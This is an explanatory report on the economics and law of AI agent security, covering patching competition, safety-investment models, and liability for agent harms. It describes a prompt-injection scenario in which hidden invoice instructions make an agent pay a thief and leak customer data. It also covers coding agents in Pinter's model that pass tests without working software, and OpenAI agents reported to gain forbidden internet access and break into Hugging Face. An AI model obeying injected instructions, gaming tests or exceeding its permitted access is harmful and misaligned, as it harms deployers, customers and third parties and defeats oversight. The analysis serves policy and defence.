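*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the trade-off between launching software early with bugs and fixing them before launch. Once a vendor has written a patch, sending it to another customer costs almost nothing. If a patch takes $200,000 of programmers' time, the total cost is about the same for a thousand customers or a million. By contrast, a carmaker that had to spend $100 on each of a million faulty cars would pay $100 million. The software vendor can therefore launch early with more bugs and repair them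 later for a larger market, and the more it invests in patching, the earlier it can launch.

A monopolist in the model still launches later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because customers would gain more from using a buggier version sooner. When two firms compete, the one whose product offers customers more value always launches earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but earlier use and better patches make up for them. So in this model competition lowers quality at launch, but customers may still be better off. The 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later* adds that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist launches with more bugs than a maker of physical goods but spends more on support afterwards.

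The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, and it is less reassuring for agents than for word processors. A patch cannot recover the $48,000 that an agent has sent to a thief, and vendors can only partly patch prompt injection. A vendor that hosts its agent can update every customer at once, but people who run OpenClaw on their own computers may keep an old version for months.

### What happened to patches when rivals appeared

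The best evidence from real markets is about how quickly vendors fix flaws after launch. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affected many vendors with flaws that affected few, to test whether vendors patched faster when more of them had the same flaw. Vendors often share a flaw, for instance because they use the same code. The data covered many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003.

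Vendors patched faster when other vendors had the same flaw, for two reasons. Customers could compare direct rivals and punish the slowest. And the first vendor to publish a patch, even one in another market, revealed the flaw to attackers, who could then use it against products that were still unpatched. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an early workshop version of the study, estimated that competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average and the threat of disclosure by another 24. Products with 10% more sales got their patches about two and a half days sooner. The final estimates may differ.

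Many agents share a model, so a trick that works on one vendor's product will often work on several. If the same pressures apply to agents, vendors should be quick to repair flaws they share, at least where a repair exists.

Evidence from web browsers suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied browser patches from 2009 to 2018 and found that vendors responded faster when the market was more concentrated, though less so once one vendor became too dominant. An earlier version, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), gives the reasoning and effect sizes, using data from 2007 to 2016.

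Browsers are free, so in Jo's model firms compete on security alone and earn a fixed amount from advertising for each user. A monopolist spends nothing on security, because its users have no other browser to switch to. With two firms, each spends heavily to win users from the other. As more firms enter, each wins a smaller share of users by improving its security, and with eight firms, each provides about a third less security than with two. Loyal users weaken the incentive further, because they stay whatever the firm does.

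To test this, Jo collected 586 browser flaws that researchers had reported to Microsoft, Google, Apple or Mozilla. Vendors took an average of 100 days to patch a flaw. With one fewer rival in the market, they patched about five days sooner, after adjusting for the flaw's severity and type, the software's age, the vendor and the general trend over time. In one of Jo's two statistical methods, losing a rival cut patching time by about 7% for browsers with less than 40% of the market, but the same estimates imply that it made patching about 21% slower for browsers above 40%. The other method showed no clear difference between the two groups.

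Five days in 100 is a small effect, and there is less evidence for it than the count of 586 flaws suggests. Every browser faces the same number of rivals in any one quarter, so Jo has only 40 quarters of market conditions to compare, and the number of firms ranged only from four to eight. Three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. If Microsoft reorganised its security team as the number of rivals fell, it would be hard to tell from the data which change caused the effect.

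Public deadlines seem to have mattered more. Vendors released patches nearly 50 days sooner for flaws that became public on the researchers' normal schedule. Some of that difference probably arises because a quick patch can lead researchers to publish on time.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Arora and colleagues compared flaws that affected many vendors with flaws that affected few, whereas Jo compared one market at different times. A browser vendor may spend less on security when it has many rivals, yet still hurry to patch a flaw it shares with one of them if the flaw is about to become public. Neither study measured how secure the products were at launch, when the pressure to rush should be greatest.

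### Tsoy's model of the supply chain

Patching studies offer little evidence about firms that build on someone else's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a single developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use its model in a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency is then fined or loses reputation.

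The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Each deployer can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer uses, k is the amount the deployer adds, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data carry over to the deployer's particular work. The cost would be a if training were perfect, b scales the added cost of imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data help. One of Gordon and Loeb's two families of breach functions has the same shape. The developer's training helps every deployer, while a deployer's own training helps only that deployer.

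Tsoy compares the outcome with two benchmarks, industry profit and market welfare. Industry profit is the combined profit of the developer and the deployers. Market welfare adds what consumers gain from buying the deployers' products, but in the main model it leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas with β = 1, for cases where deployers add some training of their own. Product similarity runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

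| Number of deployers | Product similarity | Safety data compared with the best for industry profit | Compared with the best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 15% more | 13% less |
| 2 | 0.8 | 29% more | 6% less |
| 5 | 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 5 | 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Deployers always invest more than would maximise industry profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take bookings from its rivals. The agency gains from those bookings, but within the industry they only move from one firm to another. But in three of the four cases, deployers invest less than would maximise market welfare. Neither benchmark includes losses to strangers, so even the 9% excess in the last row could be under-investment once those are counted.

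With a similarity of 0.8, each of five deployers ends up with about 20% less safety data than each of two, because it sells less and so saves less by making each sale safer. The excess in the table grows with more rivals only because the best amount for the industry falls even further.

The developer, by contrast, invests too little in safer training. Such training makes the model more valuable to deployers, but the developer has already paid for it by the time they negotiate, and it receives only part of the extra value in fees. If it gets half under a subscription contract, ρ is 0.5 and deployers are adding data of their own, it uses only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone and benefits from whatever the others pay for. Better training by the developer could be cheaper than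 having every deployer repair the same weakness separately, so this may be the more important half of Tsoy's result.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Bad advice from a travel chatbot fits that description better than an attack by someone who keeps looking for cases the training missed. The model has only one developer, so developers cannot race each other, and safety training does not delay anyone's launch. It therefore can't refute the rushing game, which is entirely about delay. It does show that competing deployers can have a reason to improve an agent they already use, provided that its accidents cost them money.

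### Can prices discipline an agent?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices could restrain the agents themselves. The paper models agents that nobody has hacked but that spend some of their computing capacity on a task their owners did not authorise. For instance, a coding agent might find ways to pass its tests without producing software that works. Its objective includes both its owner's profit and its test score, and the owner cannot directly control how it divides its computing capacity.

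Falling wages somewhat limit how much agents neglect useful work. If agents everywhere neglect it, firms have less use for human engineers, and engineers' wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful agent work more profitable. Since the agents care about profit, they shift some capacity back to what their owners wanted.

A shared risk weakens this effect. In the model, more unauthorised work across the economy raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output but does not affect the agents' test scores. If the loss would destroy half of output, firms expect to keep 95% of their income when its chance is 10%, but only 80% when its chance is 40%. The higher risk makes useful work less rewarding for the agent without reducing the reward for cheating on the test, so the agent cheats more, which raises the risk again. The economy can then settle in either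 a good state with little cheating or a bad one with a lot. Each firm ignores its own effect on the common risk when it buys more AI capacity, so firms can buy too much, although in Pinter's example with two industries, one of them buys too little.

Checking the agents more closely helps less than a single firm would expect, because when every firm does it, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking can still leave people better off. This resembles the result in Choi's model that a regulator might prefer less deployment to a bigger security budget.

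All of this assumes that agents respond to their owner's profit. An agent that cared only about its test score would ignore wages. Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values for the model's parameters. Their central estimates, which are informed guesses, implied little cheating and only one stable outcome. The mechanism also does not address prompt injection, in which an outsider supplies the agent's goal.

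### When competition helps

Competition is most likely to improve security when customers can see a problem and leave because of it. Customers will be able to see a flaw that several vendors share and that will soon become public, and the early patching study suggests that vendors respond. But customers can see only some of an agent's default settings. A customer trying two agents will notice at once which one keeps asking for permission, but may never learn which one stores its keys unencrypted. A vendor facing close competition therefore has a reason to remove the permission prompts and put off encrypting the keys.

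The rush to launch also depends on how much a vendor gains by being first. If firms could move their instructions, permissions and records to another agent in an afternoon, a vendor would lose less by launching second, and its existing customers could punish a breach by leaving. Easier switching could reduce the rush without security rules, but it would also help firms move to cheaper, less secure agents.

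But even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for controls that protect only strangers, so a vendor that added them would have higher costs than its rivals and little extra revenue. Stronger competition can therefore make under-investment worse when outsiders bear the loss.

To measure how much vendors rush, researchers could have the same testers attack the first versions of agents launched within weeks of a rival's product and of agents that had no rivals. OpenClaw's advisories could not answer this question because there is no similar agent without rivals to compare it with. The testers would also need to repeat the attacks a year later, because a vendor that rushed its first version may have secured the agent by version 3.

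## Who is legally liable for an agent's damage now?

In the rushing game, both vendors waited once they expected a large enough penalty. Courts can impose a similar penalty by making a company pay for the damage its agent causes. Neither the United States nor the EU has a general law on who pays when an AI agent does harm, so victims rely mainly on contracts, negligence law and product liability. These cover some losses much better than others.

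Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders and pays for timber, and can open customers' orders to see what wood is needed. The attacker's hidden instructions make it pay $48,000 to the wrong account and email out a file with the names, addresses and phone numbers of 5,000 customers. The firm spends another $60,000 on investigating the breach and warning people. The timber supplier gets its money three weeks late. The customers each lose perhaps $40 in time and money dealing with scam calls, or $200,000 in total.

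### Claims against the attacker and the deployer

The attacker is liable for all of this, but is probably anonymous, abroad or both. A bank can sometimes freeze a stolen payment if it hears about the theft quickly, but the furniture maker learned of this one only after 21 days. The furniture maker's bank will probably refuse a refund, because American law generally lets a bank rely on a business payment order that passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security check.

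The timber supplier has the simplest claim. Paying a thief does not settle a debt, so the furniture maker still owes the supplier $48,000, and perhaps interest (about $280 for three weeks at 10% a year). The answer might change if the attacker had written from the supplier's own hacked account. In one such case, a car dealer bought 20 Ford Explorers from another dealer and wired the price, more than $700,000, to hackers who were using the seller's email. In 2018 a federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the loss.

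The furniture maker cannot avoid liability by blaming its agent. Air Canada tried something like this after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The decision does not bind other courts, but few judges are likely to disagree with it.

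Customers would have to sue for negligence, which means showing that the firm owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a firm fails to take reasonable care if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The harm includes everyone's losses, so the furniture maker would fail the test by skipping the $5 check on changed supplier records. The check prevents an average of $8 in losses, though only $2 of that would fall on the firm.

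Proving a loss that courts recognise is often harder than proving carelessness. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the claims of 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly linked them to a list of terrorists and other criminals. It held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages in federal court because their files had not gone to any outside business, and a risk of future harm was not enough. The furniture maker's customers have a stronger case because a criminal has their details, but American courts disagree about how much misuse a victim must show.

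Some laws avoid this difficulty by setting a fixed sum. California lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each if a business's poor security exposes certain kinds of data. If the stolen file had contained customers' email addresses and passwords, 5,000 Californians could together have claimed at least $500,000. But names, postal addresses and phone numbers are not among those kinds of data, and the law applies mostly to larger businesses.

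### The rule against claims for purely financial loss

Under the economic loss rule, many courts also refuse negligence claims by people who have lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. In 2015 a gas storage site near Los Angeles began to leak. The leak lasted for months and thousands of residents moved out, so local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, although it accepted that the losses were real. If a business two miles away could sue, the court would have had to explain why one three miles away, or its suppliers, could not.

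The same reasoning applies to agents, because one compromised agent can cost thousands of people small amounts of money. But it also protects deployers whose carelessness hurts only a few, identifiable victims. Suppose the attacker used the furniture maker's email account to send a false invoice to a hotel that had never dealt with the company, and the hotel paid $30,000. The hotel lost only money and has no contract with the furniture maker, so it would have difficulty suing in many American states.

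Courts have applied the rule inconsistently to stolen data. After hackers took about 2.4 million card numbers from the grocery chain Schnucks, banks had to replace cards and refund customers. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that Illinois and Missouri law did not let the banks recover those costs from Schnucks, partly because contracts within the card networks already divided such losses. That year, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed employees of the hospital group UPMC to sue for negligence after thieves used their stolen data to file false tax returns. The court found that UPMC had a duty to protect data it required from employees, whatever their contracts said. A customer who had to give the furniture maker an address would have some chance with this argument in Pennsylvania, but less in Illinois.

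### What the vendor's and developer's contracts allow

The furniture maker will want the vendor to share its $108,000 loss, but the contract probably prevents that. Such contracts usually contain a disclaimer, which says what the vendor does not promise, and a liability cap, which limits what the vendor pays if it breaks the promises it does make. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a warning from Anthropic's terms that an agent's actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended". ConductAtlas also interprets the terms for Claude.ai, Anthropic's own product for users, as making users fully responsible for what Claude does on their behalf.

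Salesforce, which sells agents under the name Agentforce, has long used a standard contract that caps each side's liability at what the customer paid for the service "in the twelve months preceding the first incident". The contract also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. If the furniture maker paid $1,000 a month under a similar cap, it could recover at most $12,000, or 11% of its loss. It would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the vendor never promised that the agent would resist hidden instructions.

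Vendors often add an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone else sues the customer. Salesforce's standard indemnity covers claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property, so it would help a customer accused of using stolen code but not one whose agent had leaked contact details. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap on liability for data breaches, but small customers usually have to accept the standard terms or buy elsewhere.

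These terms do not stop the customers, the supplier or the hotel from suing the vendor, because none of them agreed to the terms. Courts also refuse to enforce some clauses. For example, California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes a prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which warned investors that customers and users might bring claims over agents' actions and that the legal framework was uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the uncertainty extended to the company's contractual protections. This suggests that Anthropic's lawyers do not regard the standard terms as a complete defence. The disclosure is not a forecast of large payouts, because a company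 selling shares has good reason to list every risk it can think of, as investors may sue over one it left out. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the public filing in October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks.

### Suing the vendor or developer without a contract

The furniture maker bought its agent from the vendor and may have no contract with the developer of the agent's underlying model. In that case, no contractual cap limits its claim against the developer, but it also can't sue the developer for breach of contract, and the economic loss rule is likely to block a negligence claim.

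Product liability could help a victim with a physical injury or damaged property. In much of the United States, a manufacturer is strictly liable for some defects, so it must pay even if it took reasonable care. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have not settled whether they apply to software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims over the design of a Character.AI chatbot after her son's suicide, but the parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Even if an agent counts as a product, the $48,000 is a purely financial loss, which courts usually leave to contract law rather than product liability.

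Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to avoid strict liability for AI makers as long as judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Victims would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or protecting its system. That is hard while there is no agreed standard of reasonable care for agents. A vendor could point out that no known method stops every prompt injection. The victim would then need to name a precaution the vendor should have taken, such as disabling the agent's permission to edit bank details by default.

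Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that victims don't always need to know what happened inside a model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer a fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for the invoice agent, because the vendor can blame the deployer for granting too much authority, and the deployer can reply that the vendor's default settings encouraged this.

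### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles some of these questions. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Agents placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

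A victim must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. An agent is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when they judge this. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. If the model was a defective component, the victim can sue its developer as well as the agent's vendor. A company owes the victim no less because a hacker exploited the defect, and no contract can exclude its liability.

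These are strong rights, but only individuals have them, and only for certain losses.

| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injures someone, including through a medically recognised psychological condition | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, because the data had no professional use |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No |
| Pays a company's $48,000 to a thief | No |
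| Leaks a customer's address | Not for the leak alone |

The furniture maker's case would therefore fall almost entirely outside the directive. Its customers would do better under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which lets them claim for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can count as harm. The burden of proof is also on the firm, which has to show that its security was appropriate.

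Whether the hotel has a claim depends on the country. French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, while Germany's main negligence provision does not cover such loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made claims under national law easier to prove. In some cases a court could have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. But the proposal would not have given the hotel a claim where national law denied one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did.

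### AB 316 and the proposals in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars one defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law covers the furniture maker as well as the vendor and the developer.

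AB 316 does not make any of them automatically liable. The victim must still have a valid claim, and defendants can argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. The law makes little difference in prompt injection cases, because a company whose agent obeyed a false invoice would blame the attacker, not the agent's autonomy. It matters more when nobody attacked the agent, as with the AI assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

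Senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some claims over tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers disclose how the tools work. Neither bill has become law. Axios describes the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, as the main AI-specific federal law so far.

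### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The first prominent test of these rules for agents began on 29 September 2026, when the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

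LASST says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. That law lets the computer's owner sue for damages, but Hugging Face has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and attributed its inaction to "structural reasons", which he did not specify. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge illegal business practices if they have lost money or property themselves. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under this law. LASST wants its legal fees and a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission, including through its agents. Hugging Face would therefore receive nothing even if LASST won.

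LASST says it qualifies to sue because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the incident. A 2023 ruling gives this argument some support. California's Supreme Court held that the California Medical Association could sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds, after the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy. OpenAI can still argue that the briefings were part of LASST's normal work.

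The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. Lotz reports that LASST accuses employees or officers of acting "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's best evidence is probably the timing. According to the complaint, OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal software tool, took the tool offline, and resumed the tests two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 10 July. This timing could show that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking their limits, though perhaps not that they would enter another company's systems.

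OpenAI told reporters that the incident was serious but that the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions by early December 2026.

### Official inquiries and the word "rogue"

Officials have powers that LASST lacks, such as demanding internal documents. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a group of states and, separately, the attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. Florida has gone furthest. In late September, as part of a lawsuit it began in June, it asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such cases can change a company's behaviour, but fines usually go to the government rather than the victims.

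Nguyen and colleagues would rather investigators start with what managers decided than with why the agents misbehaved. They worry that starting with the agents would make the incident look like an unforeseeable accident in a mysterious machine, as a company's defence lawyers would want. OpenAI's staff saw agents gaining forbidden internet access on 26 May and did not stop them. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI then resumed the tests on 7 July, although it had just discovered the takeover of its internal tool. Nguyen and colleagues call these conventional failures of safeguards, and see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control.

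This is persuasive about the decision to resume the tests, which people made after a warning. But investigators must also consider the agents' behaviour, because a company is negligent only if it could have foreseen some harm of that kind, and what it could foresee depends on what its agents had done before. Calling the agents "rogue" can therefore weaken the company's defence, since a company that knew its agents were dangerous has less excuse for failing to contain them. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew about hundreds of rogue agents and failed to rein them in.

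Calling an ordinary deployer's agent "rogue" would obscure a different decision, the firm's decision to give the agent its permissions. The furniture maker's agent used a permission to edit bank details that someone at the firm had given it. A court would learn more about the firm's care by asking who approved that permission, and why, than by asking why the agent treated the invoice as genuine.

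### Losses that fall in the liability gap

A liability gap exists where no party able to prevent a harm can in practice be made to pay for it. The furniture maker's own $108,000 loss is mostly outside the gap, because the firm bears nearly all of it and could have limited the agent's authority. The supplier's $48,000 is also outside the gap, because the furniture maker still owes it.

Much of the customers' $200,000 loss would go uncompensated in the United States, because few people will sue over $40 and courts may not recognise the losses of those who join a group claim. European customers have a stronger right to compensation under the GDPR, though $40 is still hardly worth a lawsuit. The hotel probably could not recover its $30,000 in many American states, and it could not in Germany unless its claim fit an exception.

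Liability caps in contracts also add to the gap when only the vendor could have prevented the loss, as with the tokens that Salesloft stored for Drift. If a vendor's badly stored token costs a customer $100,000 and the contract caps the vendor's liability at $12,000, the customer bears the remaining $88,000.

Victims may also be unable to collect from a deployer that is clearly liable. If a breach costs other people $20 million and the firm that caused it has $5 million, the victims bear at least $15 million of the loss unless an insurer or another company pays. A victim who never learns whose agent caused the loss has nobody to sue, even if the law is clear.

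## Would stricter liability make firms invest more?

Stricter liability would probably make many firms spend more on securing their agents, provided that victims can collect damages. Evidence from payment cards suggests that firms also buy whatever gets them out of paying under such rules, whether or not it prevents much harm.

A breach costs the furniture maker $10 million and other people $20 million. Suppose a new law made the firm liable for all $20 million, but half the losses never led to a claim and half the claims failed. The firm would expect to pay for a quarter of other people's losses, or $5 million. The best security budget for the firm would rise from about $532,000 to $675,000, still well below the $995,000 that would be best for everyone.

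Even this partial liability would achieve about 60% of the possible saving, because the first extra dollars spent on security prevent the most harm. The additional $142,000 or so would cut the total expected cost to everyone from $2.43 million to $2.22 million. Courts could in principle close the rest of the gap by awarding successful victims four times their losses. But they would need to know that the firm would otherwise pay for only a quarter of losses, and the firm would need to have the money.

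### Cash-machine fraud in four countries

Anderson describes a survey of cash-machine fraud in countries with different rules about disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that a customer who complained was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

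Anderson and Moore suggest that British bank staff grew lazy because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. That could also explain why the larger budgets achieved so little. A bank that has to refund a disputed withdrawal has a reason to find out how the thief did it, which could reveal a weakness in its system that it might miss if it dismissed the complaint.

The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks may also have differed in their machines, their customers and the criminals they faced, so it does not isolate the effect of liability. But the true difference may have been larger than the recorded one, because a bank that treats complaints as customers' mistakes will probably record less fraud than occurred.

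The case also shows that higher spending is a poor test of a liability rule, since the banks under the stricter rule spent less. For agents, the closest equivalent to that rule would be to make the deployer explain a disputed payment or message, since it has the agent's logs and the victim does not. Firms would have a reason to keep their logs, because a firm that could not produce them would lose the dispute.

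### The American chip-card shift

A criminal who copies the magnetic stripe on a payment card can make a working duplicate. A chip is much harder to copy usefully because it generates a new code for every payment. American card networks used their own rules on fraud losses to encourage banks to issue chip cards and shops to install terminals that could read them.

Before 1 October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. From that date, the shop paid if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank still paid if both had adopted chips or neither had. Either side could therefore bear losses because it had adopted chips later than the other.

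Shops that kept their old terminals soon lost more to fraud after the liability shift. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, found that merchants' fraud losses on in-person payments without a PIN rose sixfold. In the year after the shift, merchants lost more than $9 per $10,000 of magnetic-stripe sales, compared with about two cents per $10,000 when both the card and the terminal used a chip.

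Adoption followed, although Fortune (2015) cited an estimated cost of $8.65 billion for the whole changeover. Visa (2016) reported that 36% of American storefronts accepted chip cards by September 2016, and PYMNTS puts the share at about 75% for March 2019. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal grew from less than 5% of in-person credit and debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

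The effect on fraud is much less clear. Visa's *Chip technology helps reduce counterfeit fraud by 76 percent* (2019) compares counterfeit fraud in late 2018 with the quarter before the shift, but only at merchants that had fully switched to chips. Criminals who met a chip terminal in one shop could try another. The national figures for debit cards include merchants that had fully switched and those that hadn't. The Kansas City Fed calculated these figures, and Hayashi updated them in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026).

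| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and similar networks | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Networks that traditionally require a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 | $2.20 |

In Australia and France the rate was about 10 cents in 2021. American fraud may have stayed high partly because chip cards still had a magnetic stripe. Criminals copied the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal would read the stripe instead. The rule rewarded shops for having a chip terminal, and most of them got one. But the bank generally pays for this kind of fraud when the shop has a chip terminal, so the shop has little financial reason to refuse the card.

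Service stations allow a closer comparison, because for several years the new rule covered their shops but not their pumps. Visa's *Time to Upgrade to EMV® at the Pump* reports that 84% of transactions inside used chips, compared with 6% at the pump. Counterfeit fraud fell by 46% in a year inside stations that had adopted chips and rose by 36% at the pumps. But pumps were also much more expensive to convert. American Banker's *EMV's delay at the pump could greatly improve security* mentions having to rip up concrete, and the networks moved the deadline from 2017 to 2020 to give owners more time. Digital Transactions' *‘Tens of Thousands of Dollars’ in Fraud for Operators* reports a further delay to April 2021. Cost may explain some of the difference in adoption, and some of the fraud at the pumps may have moved there from the shops.

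### Did the fraud move online?

Chips in payment cards don't prevent fraud in purchases where the buyer types in the card number. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimates that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Criminals seem to have switched to remote fraud, and total fraud rose.

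But people were also buying more online, so some increase was likely anyway. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, therefore looked at fraud as a share of spending. On Visa, Mastercard and similar debit networks, remote fraud rose from $14.30 to $16.90 per $10,000 in the two years before the shift, and by less than $2 in the two years after it. Remote fraud surged in many other countries when they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because they could still use copied stripes and stolen cards in shops, and that American firms already had better tools against online fraud.

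The chip-card case is good evidence that liability can make firms buy a particular control, but only weak evidence that liability reduces fraud overall. A similar rule for agents might excuse any deployer from liability if it had bought a monitoring product. Many firms would buy one, but some would ignore its alerts.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Lawmakers can make firms pay only for harm that results from carelessness (negligence) or for all the harm their agents cause (strict liability). An article in Just Security gives the usual argument for a negligence rule in software, which is that nobody can write perfectly secure code, so a strict rule would punish companies for flaws they could not have prevented. The argument seems even stronger for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

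Strict liability doesn't require firms to make their agents perfectly secure. A firm can spend a sensible amount on security, pay for the harm that still occurs, and stay in business if its agent is worth the total cost. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that the difficulty of writing good software is a reason to impose liability.

If courts worked perfectly, strict liability and negligence would both lead the furniture maker to spend $995,000. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $730,000 for other people's losses. Under negligence, with reasonable care set at $995,000, the victims would bear those losses themselves.

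Negligence works better than strict liability when few claims succeed. If the firm expects to pay for only a quarter of other people's losses, strict liability raises its budget to $675,000. Under negligence it would still spend $995,000, because meeting the standard frees it from every claim. Its total cost, including its own expected losses, would be $1.36 million if it met the standard and $1.45 million if it did not. In this example, the firm complies if it would otherwise expect to pay for at least a sixth of others' losses.

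That advantage depends on a court knowing what reasonable care is, which nobody has settled for agents. A court may also find it easier to judge a firm's security measures than its decision to use an agent. Suppose the agent saves the furniture maker $1.7 million over the period. Under negligence the firm's own costs are $1.36 million, so it deploys the agent, even though the full cost to everyone is $2.09 million, more than the agent saves. Full strict liability would make the firm narrow the agent's authority or do without it. This is a substantial point in favour of strict liability in Choi's model, where much of the problem is too much deployment.

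### Deployer, vendor or developer?

As Anderson and Moore note, legal theorists have long accepted that liability should fall on the party best able to manage the risk. For AI agents, that party depends on the type of failure.

| What went wrong | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The firm let an agent that reads strangers' email edit bank details | The deployer, or the vendor if this was the default setting |
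| Thieves took access tokens from the product's servers | The vendor |
| The model obeyed an attack that later training could have blocked | The developer |
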